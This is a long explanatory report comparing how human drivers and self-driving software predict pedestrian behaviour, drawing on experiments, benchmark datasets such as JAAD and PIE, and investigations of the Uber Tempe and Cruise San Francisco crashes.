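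That result concerns what pedestrians can see of drivers. Drivers usually have the better view, since pedestrians aren't behind a reflective windscreen. Drivers also respond to being looked at. *Safe Crossings*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which people waiting at a crossing either stared at the driver's face or looked just above the driver's head. Of the 2,560 drivers, about 68% of those stared at stopped, compared with about 45% of the others. They may have taken the stare as a sign that the person wanted to cross, or they may simply have felt guilty about driving on.

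Pedestrians also respond to eye contact from drivers. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022), 1,835 people watched videos of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. They held it down more when the driver made eye contact. Eye contact can therefore influence a crossing decision, though most crossings don't depend on it.

If people mostly sort out who goes first by watching each other move, a machine that measures movement precisely has most of the information it needs in an ordinary encounter, which weakens one argument for human drivers. But Lee and colleagues chose roads with a 50 km/h limit and avoided rush hour. They expect more deliberate signalling at low speeds, at short distances and when two people are each waiting for the other to go. Pedestrians are also most likely to wave a car through or hesitate in those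 encounters. The 6% who gestured may include many of the people who are hardest to read.

### Testing people with cut-off videos

Researchers usually measure this skill by showing people a video of a pedestrian, stopping it, and asking what happens next. For *Exploring Collective Theory of Mind on Pedestrian Behavioral Intentions*, Elahi, Li and Tian (2024) recruited 120 US car owners online and used 70 clips from 24 driving videos. Each clip stopped one, three or five seconds before a chosen moment. For about half the clips, the pedestrian started or stopped walking between the end of the clip and that moment.

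When the researchers asked what the pedestrian would be doing at that moment, 76% of answers were that they would carry on as before, and only 51% of answers were right. A second group was asked whether the pedestrian would start walking (or stop). The group's collective answer was right for 67% of the clips, and for 79% of those that ended one second before that moment.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks because these scores are for groups of ten people, and a car has only one driver. A clip counted as correct if at least five of the ten got it right, which would happen 62% of the time if they all answered by tossing coins. Even with the better question, individual answers were right 52% of the time.

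The test was also rather unfair to people. On a real street, most pedestrians will still be doing in one second what they are doing now, so it is usually sensible to expect them to carry on, but that assumption worked badly with these clips. Drivers also rarely need to know what someone will be doing at an exact moment five seconds away. But the bias towards continuity matters for unusual behaviour, because a driver who shares it will be slow to anticipate a pedestrian who stops halfway across or turns back.

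People did much better on an easier task in *NightSteps*, a set of night-time dashcam clips from six cities. Takken and You (2026) gave 115 two-second clips to five licensed drivers and two general-purpose AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.5. Each clip ended at the moment when the pedestrian either began to cross or didn't. The pedestrian crossed in 32 of them, so anyone who always answered that the pedestrian wouldn't cross would have scored 72%.

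| | Correct overall | Share of crossings predicted | Share of "will cross" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five drivers (average) | 88% | 86% | 76% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 66% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 53% | 35% |
| Always "no" | 72% | 0% | – |

The drivers beat the models most clearly when the pedestrian did cross, which is when a wrong answer would be most dangerous. In one New York clip, a lamppost briefly hid a poorly lit pedestrian. All five drivers kept track of the pedestrian and correctly predicted a crossing, while Gemini did not. But in a Buenos Aires clip, a person came out quickly from behind a large object and stopped at the last moment. All five drivers wrongly predicted a crossing, and neither model did. ChatGPT also got every Tokyo clip right, compared with 87% for the drivers.

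Five people is a small sample, and only one person labelled the correct answers. The two models, both since superseded, were chatbots that had to interpret edited video from a single prompt, whereas a self-driving car has lidar, several camera angles and software built for the job. The study does show that people can do this task well when the moment of decision is close, though Elahi and colleagues' results alone might suggest otherwise.

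A purpose-built model came much closer to human performance in an older experiment. Wirth, Krane and colleagues (2019), in *What Does a Good Prediction Look Like?*, showed 32 people 22 traffic videos of about ten seconds each and asked them to mark where a pedestrian would be 2.5 seconds later and how sure they were. A neural network made predictions for the same pedestrians. The network predicted position more accurately, while people were slightly better at predicting direction. People were also overconfident, giving narrower margins of uncertainty than the network even though their errors were larger. Wirth and colleagues had assumed that human prediction is good enough for driving, and they described the two as surprisingly close. They thought people might be using the wider traffic scene in ways the network couldn't, but they did not test this and noticed no sign of it.

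Other comparisons are harder to use. Theisen and colleagues say that human observers outperform technical systems at predicting crossings well in advance, but the study they cite, *Will the Pedestrian Cross?* (2014), tested methods more than a decade old. Elahi and colleagues suggest that people stay more accurate than algorithms when predicting more than two seconds ahead, but they took the algorithms' scores from other papers that used different videos. Studies of what pedestrians intend, rather than what they go on to do, have an inherent problem. *PIE* (2019), a widely used dataset, takes its reference answers from human judgements, so disagreeing with people counts as an error even if the people are wrong.

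### Failing to look, and failing to yield

Video experiments test how well people read a pedestrian they are already looking at, but real drivers often aren't looking at the right person. Someone turning right may be looking left for a gap in the traffic while a pedestrian steps off the kerb on the other side. Drivers can also look straight at a pedestrian and not register them, especially when they are searching for something else, such as another car. Crash investigators call this "looked but failed to see".

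Drivers who notice a pedestrian can still misread them. According to *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, misinterpretation is among the most common factors in pedestrian accidents. Both sides make this mistake, so in some of these accidents the pedestrian will have misread the driver.

Many drivers also fail to give way when they should. At the marked crossing in Munich where Lee and colleagues watched 71 encounters, 73% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. Some of the other drivers may have misjudged whether the person wanted to cross. Misjudgment is a weaker explanation in the Czech city of Olomouc, where an earlier study found that 36% of drivers failed to yield at marked crossings, even to people who were waiting to cross. In the eye-contact experiment, about a third of drivers drove on while a pedestrian at the crossing stared at them. Many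 of these drivers probably failed to stop even though they understood that the pedestrian wanted to cross.

Who the pedestrian is can also affect whether drivers stop. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial bias in driver yielding behavior at crosswalks*, had Black and white men follow the same routine at a marked crossing in Portland, Oregon. Twice as many cars passed the Black men before one stopped, and the Black men waited about a third longer than the white men. The experiment was small, with six pedestrians at one site, but it suggests that judging pedestrians by who they are, which helps drivers anticipate a child's behaviour, can also introduce prejudice.

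Human drivers still kill many pedestrians, though the number is falling in the United States. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, projects that drivers struck and killed 6,732 people on foot in 2025. That is 505 fewer than in 2024 and the third annual fall in a row, but still 5% above the pre-pandemic level. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so this is roughly one pedestrian death per 475 million miles. The total doesn't separate deaths caused by drivers misjudging a pedestrian from those caused by drunk, speeding or distracted driving.

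### Why better reading need not mean fewer collisions

To respond well to a pedestrian, a driver has to notice them, read them correctly and then act on that reading. In rough terms:

$$P(\text{good response}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{read correctly} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{read correctly})$$

Suppose a human driver notices 95% of the pedestrians who matter, reads 95% of those correctly, and gives way as they should in 80% of those cases. The driver then responds well 72% of the time. A machine that notices 99%, reads only 85% of those correctly, and gives way as it should in 99% of those cases responds well 83% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a poor response usually causes delay or annoyance rather than a collision. But they show how human drivers could read people better than a machine and still respond worse overall, given how often drivers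 in Munich and Olomouc failed to yield.

The size of that advantage depends on the situation. When someone is walking steadily towards the kerb, the evidence for any human advantage is weak, and Wirth and colleagues' network was already better at predicting position. The evidence is stronger when the person's movement is uninformative and the driver has to use other cues. In one *NightSteps* clip from Madrid, a pedestrian stood motionless at a red light, which then turned green. The five drivers and both models all predicted that the person would stay put, because none of them could see the light. A driver at the scene might have seen it, or guessed from the traffic that it was about to change. An ADS could use the same information, but only if its developers had given it a way to connect the light with the person.

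Human drivers' advantage is most plausible with people who wave, hesitate or direct traffic, but the evidence for it there is mainly everyday experience. None of these experiments focused on such people or compared human drivers with a commercial ADS. If drivers are much better at these encounters, crash statistics may barely show it, because most of the negotiation happens at low speed, where a misunderstanding usually leaves both sides waiting.

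## How do self-driving systems predict what a pedestrian will do, and where do they fail?

Prediction software does well when a pedestrian's movements already show what they are going to do. It does worse when someone hesitates, when it has to forecast several seconds ahead, or when the street is in a city missing from the training data. General-purpose AI models have also been poor at working out what someone making a hand gesture wants a driver to do. Nearly all of this evidence comes from university researchers' models, and the software in robotaxis may be better.

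### From detection to a set of possible paths

*From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three stages. Software first detects and classifies people, then tracks them and forecasts their paths, and finally tries to infer what they intend.

In detection, a neural network draws a labelled box around each person in the camera image. Tracking links the boxes from one image to the next, so the system can match a woman in the current image to the same woman a tenth of a second earlier. It needs that link to calculate her speed and direction. If she passes behind a lamppost and the tracker treats her as a new person when she comes out, the system loses its record of her earlier movements.

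The system also has to turn her posture and surroundings into numbers. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) describes a way of doing this that is unusually easy to follow. For each of 16 video frames, which together cover about half a second, the model receives the pedestrian's position in the image and codes for whether she is standing or walking, which way she is moving, whether she is looking at the car, and whether she is making a hand gesture. Other codes describe the car's own motion, the number of lanes, and any crossing or traffic light. A transformer, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each input in light of the others, uses all this to estimate the probability that she will cross one to two seconds later. Many other models work from raw images, which makes it harder to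 tell what cues they rely on.

Trajectory prediction gives the planner several possible paths, each with its own probability, rather than a single probability of crossing. For a woman waiting at the kerb, the forecast might be an 85% chance that she stays put, 10% that she walks straight across and 5% that she sets off along the pavement. Each path is a series of positions with a margin of error that grows over time. An average of the three would show her drifting slightly into the road, which she is very unlikely to do. Developers can train such a model without labelling intentions, because the rest of each recording shows where the person went.

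### Choosing a speed when there is a 10% chance

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 mph, the woman is 40 metres ahead, and there is a 10% chance that she will step out just before the car reaches her. The planner can keep the car at 25 mph or slow it in advance. The figures in the table are for a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed chosen | Time lost over 40 m | If she steps out 12 m ahead | If she steps out 7 m ahead |
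|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | none | hits her at 13 mph | hits her at 23 mph |
| 20 mph | 0.9 s | stops 1.8 m short | hits her at 15 mph |
| 15 mph | 2.4 s | stops 5.4 m short | stops 0.4 m short |

One way to choose is to add up the costs of each speed:

$$\text{expected cost} = \text{time lost} + p \times H$$

Here $p$ is the chance that she steps out and $H$ is the harm of the collision that would follow, expressed in seconds of delay. Slowing to 20 mph delays the car by 0.9 seconds and prevents the collision if she steps out 12 metres ahead. With $p$ at 0.1, slowing is worthwhile if hitting her is worse than a nine-second delay. Even if the developers treated the collision as no worse than an hour's delay, the car should slow down whenever $p$ is above 1 in 4,000.

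If a pedestrian has a 10% chance of stepping into the road, the car should clearly slow down. But a city car passes people at the kerb all day and can't crawl past all of them, so its software has to distinguish a 10% chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance. A model that only outputs yes or no is little help, because "won't cross" is the more likely outcome in both cases. The probabilities also have to be well calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the people given a 10% chance should step out. Most published tests focus on whether the yes-or-no prediction was right.

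### End-to-end systems and vision-language models

The design described so far is modular, with separate components for detecting, predicting and planning. In an end-to-end system, one network learns to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking, often by imitating recorded human driving. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) gives Waymo as an example of the modular design and Tesla's Full Self-Driving as an example of the end-to-end one.

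An end-to-end network could learn to slow down for a hesitant pedestrian by imitating drivers who did so, without engineers having to define hesitation. But when it stops for no obvious reason, there may be no forecast to inspect, so engineers can't easily tell whether it misread someone. In practice the designs overlap, since a network trained end to end can also produce forecasts.

Pu and colleagues argue that both designs neglect pedestrians' intentions. They say modular systems reduce intention to thresholds, such as braking when a collision is less than 1.5 to 2 seconds away, and ignore hesitation, eye contact and body orientation. This seems too strong, because Li and colleagues' model takes gaze and gestures as inputs and could serve as the prediction component of a modular system. Pu and colleagues' sources for the thresholds are academic papers from 2020, which are weak evidence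 of what Waymo's cars do now.

Pu and colleagues' own proposed system uses vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. This training gives them a lot of general knowledge about people that no driving dataset contains. When a simulated car enters a junction and comes within 15 metres of a pedestrian, one model describes the camera image in words. A second model takes that description, a log of how the car and pedestrian have moved, and six worked examples from real streets. It then predicts whether the pedestrian will give way to the car and classifies them as a child, an adult or a senior. If the model predicts that they will give way, the car drives on as before. Otherwise, the car brakes in up to four stages of increasing force, with larger safety margins for children and older people.

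The timing looks like a weakness. The gentlest stage of braking for a child is supposed to begin about 26 metres away, but the car doesn't use the models until it is within 15 metres. The simulator also ran in a mode that can pause simulated time until the models finish, so the results do not show that the models could respond quickly enough in a moving car.

### What the datasets contain

Researchers mostly test intention prediction on two collections of video filmed from cars. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 short clips. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) is much larger and records the car's speed, but *TrajFusionNet* (2025) notes that it was filmed only in Toronto and in clear weather. In the usual test, which *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) follows, a model receives 0.53 seconds of video and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later.

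Annotators labelled each pedestrian's position and action. According to *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021), the original action labels in both datasets are just "standing" and "walking". JAAD has separate tags for nods and hand gestures, but someone who steps off the kerb, changes their mind and steps back would be labelled as walking, standing and walking again.

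Most tests compare the prediction with whether the person went on to cross, which the video shows. PIE also labels the intention to cross separately, because a person may want to cross and never get the chance, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) explains. Crowd workers supplied the intention labels. *PSI* (2021), which introduces a third dataset, criticises such labels as subjective and earlier datasets as covering only isolated moments. In PSI, the labels change as the scene unfolds, and drivers explain in words why they think the pedestrian will or won't cross. This reveals more about how people reason, but the labels are still human opinions.

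Results on the JAAD dataset show how much a model's accuracy depends on which pedestrians it is tested on. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention with Feature Fusion and Spatio-Temporal Attention* (2021) reports that one subset has 686 people who are crossing or about to cross, and that the full set adds 2,100 who are not crossing. Many of those 2,100 are well away from the road. Li and colleagues' model was right 74% of the time on the subset and 93% of the time on the full set. Its accuracy was higher on the full set because that set has many more easy cases.

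Rare behaviour has little effect on a model's average accuracy. Suppose 2% of the pedestrians in a test behave unusually, and a model is right about 95% of the others. If it is also right about every unusual pedestrian, its accuracy is 95.1%, and if it is wrong about all of them, its accuracy is 93.1%. The same problem affects training that aims to reduce average error, because getting rare cases right reduces that error very little.

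Accuracy also counts missed crossings and false alarms together, although their consequences are very different. The model in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) was 91% accurate on the full JAAD set, compared with 93% for Li and colleagues' model. But it missed 22% of the people who crossed, while Li and colleagues' model missed 1%. About a quarter of each model's predicted crossings were false alarms.

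Some kinds of people are also scarce in the data. Zhang and colleagues found only a few studies on detecting e-scooter riders, skateboarders and people with mobility aids, which they attribute to a lack of labelled examples. They also warn that software often misclassifies people with pushchairs or luggage, or treats them as background. These errors occur in detection or classification, but they leave the prediction stage without useful input.

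### How far academic results apply to robotaxis

A robotaxi's software has far more information than an academic model. The academic model typically gets half a second of video from one camera, and it may have been trained on only a few hours of driving. A robotaxi can track a person for many seconds with cameras, lidar and radar. Its developers can also search millions of miles of recordings for hesitating pedestrians and train the software on thousands of examples.

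Academic tests can also overstate how well a model would perform on the road. Li and colleagues used human annotations of gaze, gestures and traffic lights, but a car would have to detect these itself and would sometimes get them wrong. In most tests, someone has also already picked out which pedestrian matters.

Companies rarely publish how accurate their predictions are, so outsiders can't tell which of these differences matters more. The academic results are better evidence of which situations are hard to predict than of how often a Waymo car predicts them wrongly.

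### Ambiguous behaviour

Pu and colleagues tested how accuracy changes as people's behaviour becomes more ambiguous, using 112 scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The moderately ambiguous scenes included hesitation, and the highly ambiguous ones had contradictory cues such as false starts and changes of direction.

| Simulated scenes | Number | Simple distance-and-speed rule | Same models without the six examples | Full system |
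|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear intent | 63 | 87.3% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Moderate ambiguity | 35 | 68.6% | 85.7% | 91.4% |
| High ambiguity | 14 | 42.9% | 64.3% | 71.4% |

Every method did worse as scenes became more ambiguous, which is probably the most reliable finding here. The 71.4% figure for highly ambiguous scenes is much less certain, because it represents 10 correct out of only 14. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%, and someone tossing a coin would get at least 10 right about 9% of the time. Pu and colleagues stress that the six real-world examples helped more as ambiguity increased, but the gains of 1.6, 5.7 and 7.1 percentage points amount to one scene, two scenes and one scene.

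Simulated pedestrians follow a program, so they may not hesitate the way people do. The system correctly predicted whether the pedestrian would give way in 21 of 24 real scenes from the PIE dataset. It was right about all eight adults, seven of the eight seniors and six of the eight children. It was right in 17 of the 18 scenes where the pedestrian was mostly visible, but in only four of the six where more than 15% of the body was hidden. Of the 12 pedestrians who didn't give way, it wrongly predicted that two would, which is the more dangerous mistake.

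Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, gave a model psychological cues, such as gaze, head direction and hesitation, along with the pedestrian's position and the traffic situation. The model predicted crossing intent correctly 88% of the time on the first version of the PSI dataset, which has 110 videos, but only 73% of the time on the more varied second version, which has 204.

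Removing gaze and hesitation from the model lowered its score by only 2 points on the first version, while removing the traffic situation lowered it by 15. Psychological cues may still matter more than these results suggest, because the traffic information included a numerical summary of text written by human annotators, who may have put their own reading of the pedestrian into it. If so, the model was partly copying people's judgement.

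The model also estimates how unfamiliar each case is. Leaving out the 20% of cases that looked riskiest raised accuracy on the second version from 71% to 75%. A car can't decline to predict, but it could slow down in such cases. The warning is unreliable, though. It was strong for a pedestrian who had paused near parked cars, but for someone whose legs were hidden behind parked cars it was no stronger than for a person plainly crossing in front of a stopped car.

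Its probabilities may not be accurate enough for a planner either. On the second version, the predicted chance of crossing differed from how often crossing was the right answer by an average of 19 percentage points, even after a correction. Another calculation put the gap at 4 points, which is still large if the car has to distinguish a 10% chance of crossing from a negligible one.

### Longer forecasts and unfamiliar cities

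Predicting one or two seconds ahead may not leave a car enough time to stop. Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. Only seven of the 40 papers they reviewed tested predictions four seconds ahead.

Four seconds before the event, movement is a weak sign of whether a pedestrian will cross. In the PIE dataset, 38% of the people who went on to cross were moving towards the road at that point, compared with 30% of those who didn't. Head direction was more informative, with 73% of the crossers facing the road, compared with 37% of the others. Theisen and colleagues similarly found in virtual reality that head movements give earlier warning than walking speed.

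Vinkestijn and You therefore combined two models. TrEP, an existing model, uses the pedestrian's position in the image and the car's speed. The other, a vision-language model, is prompted to check seven cues, including gaze, the traffic light and whether anyone else is crossing. They trained both on PIE, then tested them on other PIE videos and on JAAD. In the table, as in Theisen and colleagues' scores, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

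| | PIE, 4 s ahead | PIE, 2 s ahead | JAAD, 4 s ahead | JAAD, 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Vision-language model | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Both combined | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

In Toronto, TrEP did better than the vision-language model, and combining the two improved slightly on TrEP alone. On JAAD, TrEP did no better than guessing at four seconds. That test had only 59 samples, but TrEP's performance fell just as badly at three seconds. Presumably TrEP had learned patterns specific to one city and one camera position, such as where in the picture people usually are just before they cross. The vision-language model's performance fell less, perhaps because a head turned towards the road means much the same thing everywhere, but its score of 0.63 is still poor.

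After retraining, another model, ViCross, predicted almost no crossings on the JAAD dataset. It was still 70% accurate at four seconds because two-thirds of the people didn't cross, so accuracy alone would have hidden this failure.

Pu and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance fell by 25% to 40% when researchers moved a model to another region. One possible remedy is to pool data from several places, as *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) does with two countries. A robotaxi company can also record local pedestrians before opening there, so the problem may be smaller for a company that expands one city at a time.

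### Gestures

*Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) points out that a car may not learn what gestures mean from recorded driving. If an officer waves traffic forward while the light is green, the driver's response doesn't show whether they were obeying the officer or the light.

Researchers filmed an actor making eight kinds of traffic gesture, such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow", and tested how well three small vision-language models could classify the gestures in clips of about a quarter of a second. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed gestures and false alarms. Descriptions written by licensed drivers scored 0.70. One model classified 56 of the 62 clips as "stop".

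This was a pilot study in which one actor gestured indoors, a metre or two from the camera. The drivers also had an unfair advantage because they had seen the whole videos and their titles. One of them still thought "reverse" might mean "stop or slow down", so some of these gestures are hard for anyone to read in a fraction of a second. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) concludes that vision-language models can't yet read traffic gestures reliably enough from video alone, but it relies on the same datasets, so it adds little independent evidence.

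In *SafeGesture*, Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) distinguished recognising a gesture from choosing the right response to it. They took 600 photographs of six hand gestures and paired each with eight written settings, including a lane of moving traffic and a marked crossing. Five models had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses, ranging from stopping immediately to checking with a human.

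The August 2024 version of GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. Ignoring the photograph and always giving the most common answer for the setting would have scored 58.3%. Telling the models which gesture it was raised their scores by at most 3.2 points, so recognising the gesture was not the main problem. When GPT-4o recognised the gesture but chose the wrong response, it was much more likely to fail to intervene when needed than to intervene without cause. On average, the five models were right 35.4% of the time in the traffic lane and 28.8% at the crossing.

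The crossing result is open to dispute. Kim and colleagues assumed that the situation was less urgent because a vehicle had already stopped, but a model could reasonably give a different answer because the vehicle might pull away. A small group that included the authors decided the right answers, and there were only 48 combinations of gesture and setting. The photographs didn't show street scenes or movement, and newer models may do much better. Even so, the gap between naming a gesture and acting on it is wide enough that a high recognition score should not reassure anyone that a car can follow an officer's directions.

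### When the pedestrian is responding to the car

Many forecasts leave out the pedestrian's reaction to the car. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) reports that people seem to take an increase in the time until a car arrives as a sign that it is safe to cross. If the planner slows the car because of a 10% chance that someone will step out, for example, that chance may rise to 50%. Ideally the system would make a separate forecast for each speed it is considering. This is hard to learn from recordings, because each one shows only what happened at the speed the driver chose.

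In recordings of human driving, the car's motion can also reveal what a pedestrian will do. Vinkestijn and You's vision-language model scored 0.87 at two seconds on PIE when its prompt mentioned only the car's speed, about the same as the 0.86 it scored with all seven cues. Similarly, removing the car's motion from Li and colleagues' model cut its accuracy on PIE from 90% to 83%, while removing the pedestrian's behaviour cut it only to 88%.

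Part of the reason may be that the driver had already slowed for somebody who was about to cross, or for a red light. The car's speed then gives the model a hint of the driver's judgement. A self-driving car would get no such hint, because its speed depends on its own predictions. Some of these models may therefore be worse at reading pedestrians than their PIE scores suggest.

*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict a pedestrian's decision from what the pedestrian saw. The data were 6,047 samples of first-person video from people in virtual reality who were walking near automated shuttles. Given two seconds of video, a model had to predict whether the person would cross or give way in the next second. Vision-language models with no special training were right 57% to 63% of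 the time, while always answering "give way" would have been right 57% of the time. Training on the task raised accuracy to 78% or 79%.

In one of the failures, a model wrongly identified a shuttle that had stopped for the pedestrian as still moving, so it gave the wrong answer about whether the way was clear. Asking the best untrained model to reason step by step made it less accurate, and it then took two to four seconds to answer, during which a car at 25 mph would travel at least 26 metres.

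A car can't tell how a pedestrian sees the situation, and people may not treat a driverless car as they treat a human driver. Bossen and colleagues ask whether pedestrians will still use the same gestures when they know nobody is in the car to see them, and assume for now that they will. JAAD and PIE can't be used to test this assumption because people were driving the cars that recorded the footage. Robotaxi companies have the recordings needed to test it.

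## What happens on the road when a self-driving car misreads people?

Robotaxi companies keep most of their recordings private, so outsiders learn about failures mainly from crash investigations, official complaints and bystanders' videos. In the two worst cases involving people on foot, a car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 and another dragged a woman underneath it in San Francisco in 2023. The main fault in both was that the software did not recognise a person, which is different from misreading a person's behaviour. Cars that failed to understand what people wanted or what a situation called for have mostly caused blocked roads, delays and near misses.

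### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was doing all the driving, with an operator at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB investigated the crash and published a record of how the software classified her and predicted her path.

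| Seconds before impact | Classification | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | none, but now partly in the car's way |
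| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The sensors detected her when she was about 107 metres away, but the software failed to predict her path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. It then couldn't calculate her speed, so it treated her as standing still. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, but she was walking across it.

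Uber's design had another gap, which could have mattered even if the software had classified her correctly. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a marked crossing, and the nearest one was 116 metres away. Elsewhere, it could still use someone's speed to predict a path across the road, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. That would probably have been enough here, so the misclassification was the more important failure. But Uber had little excuse for the gap, because its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from junctions.

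The car had room to stop for most of this time. At 2.6 seconds before the impact, it was about 50 metres from her and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. The software didn't register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then hold off braking for one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, but it was too late for that, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

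Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, later recreated the crash on a test track. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. This is good evidence that an attentive person could have done better than the software. The crash also shows the risk of relying on people to supervise software, since the NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation. The NTSB also said that drugs might have impaired Herzberg's judgement when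 she crossed in front of the car.

Uber said it regretted the crash and would "further prioritize safety", according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The company changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, account for people crossing anywhere, and brake hard even when this would only make a collision less severe. The crash is therefore weak evidence of how often current robotaxis misclassify people.

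### The woman under the Cruise car

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which General Motors controlled, dragged a woman along a road in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) later published a law firm's investigation and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their timelines and disputed some of their conclusions.

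The woman was crossing at a junction at night, against the signal. An empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane had just set off towards her from a green light. The robotaxi's software correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived, and the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. But oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. Its driver hit her at nearly 22 mph without braking first, and the impact threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped briefly with her underneath, then moved off and dragged her about 6 metres.

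Two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi's forecasts of their paths were already consistent with a collision. According to Exponent's analysis for Cruise, the software checked whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way but not whether they might hit each other. So it predicted the woman's path across the robotaxi's lane well but did not predict the collision. Koopman argues that her being stranded in a traffic lane was itself a warning sign, since she might equally have run back in front of the robotaxi. Exponent thought that some human drivers, but not all, would have noticed the danger and braked.

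The software lost steady track of the pedestrian about two seconds before the robotaxi hit her. She landed in its lane about 6.5 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before impact, which was the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. The car sent its brake command half a second later. Exponent estimated that people need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so a human driver in that position would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the car could have stopped in time if it had responded immediately. That standard is demanding because it leaves no time for processing, but a faster response might have reduced her injuries.

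The dragging is harder to defend. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software mistook the impact for a collision with the side of the car, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software didn't recognise this because of an error in its map. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because one of its wheels was slipping against her body. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

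Exponent accepted that an alert driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. A human driver's advantage is clearest in this incident of all those here, although it doesn't involve reading anyone's behaviour. A driver would have seen a woman in front of the car, felt a bump and concluded that she was underneath.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. It estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total, so even a perfect safety record until then would have provided almost no evidence about this fault.

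The investigation also showed how much the public depends on a company's own account. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video for the regulators but did not point out the dragging, and it never told journalists about it. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later. The company said it deeply regretted its failures and has since closed its robotaxi business.

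A Waymo car had the opposite problem in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025. It stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out and stayed there until an emergency crew lifted it, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo said that he had opened the door at 35 mph and tried to leave before the car had stopped. A passer-by heard him screaming for help, and a driver would probably have heard him too and rolled off his foot. The Cruise car should have stayed still but this one probably should have moved, so the software has to work out where the person is instead of following one fixed rule after a collision.

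### Failures to yield at crossings

Cruise's best-known near miss happened in August 2023, two months before the dragging. According to The Frisc, a local news site, two women and two children were walking across a marked crossing in San Francisco when a Cruise car accelerated towards them, braked briefly and swerved around them. Another driver's dashcam recorded it. Boing Boing's *Driverless car in San Francisco almost runs over moms and kids* (2023) says the car swerved at the last second.

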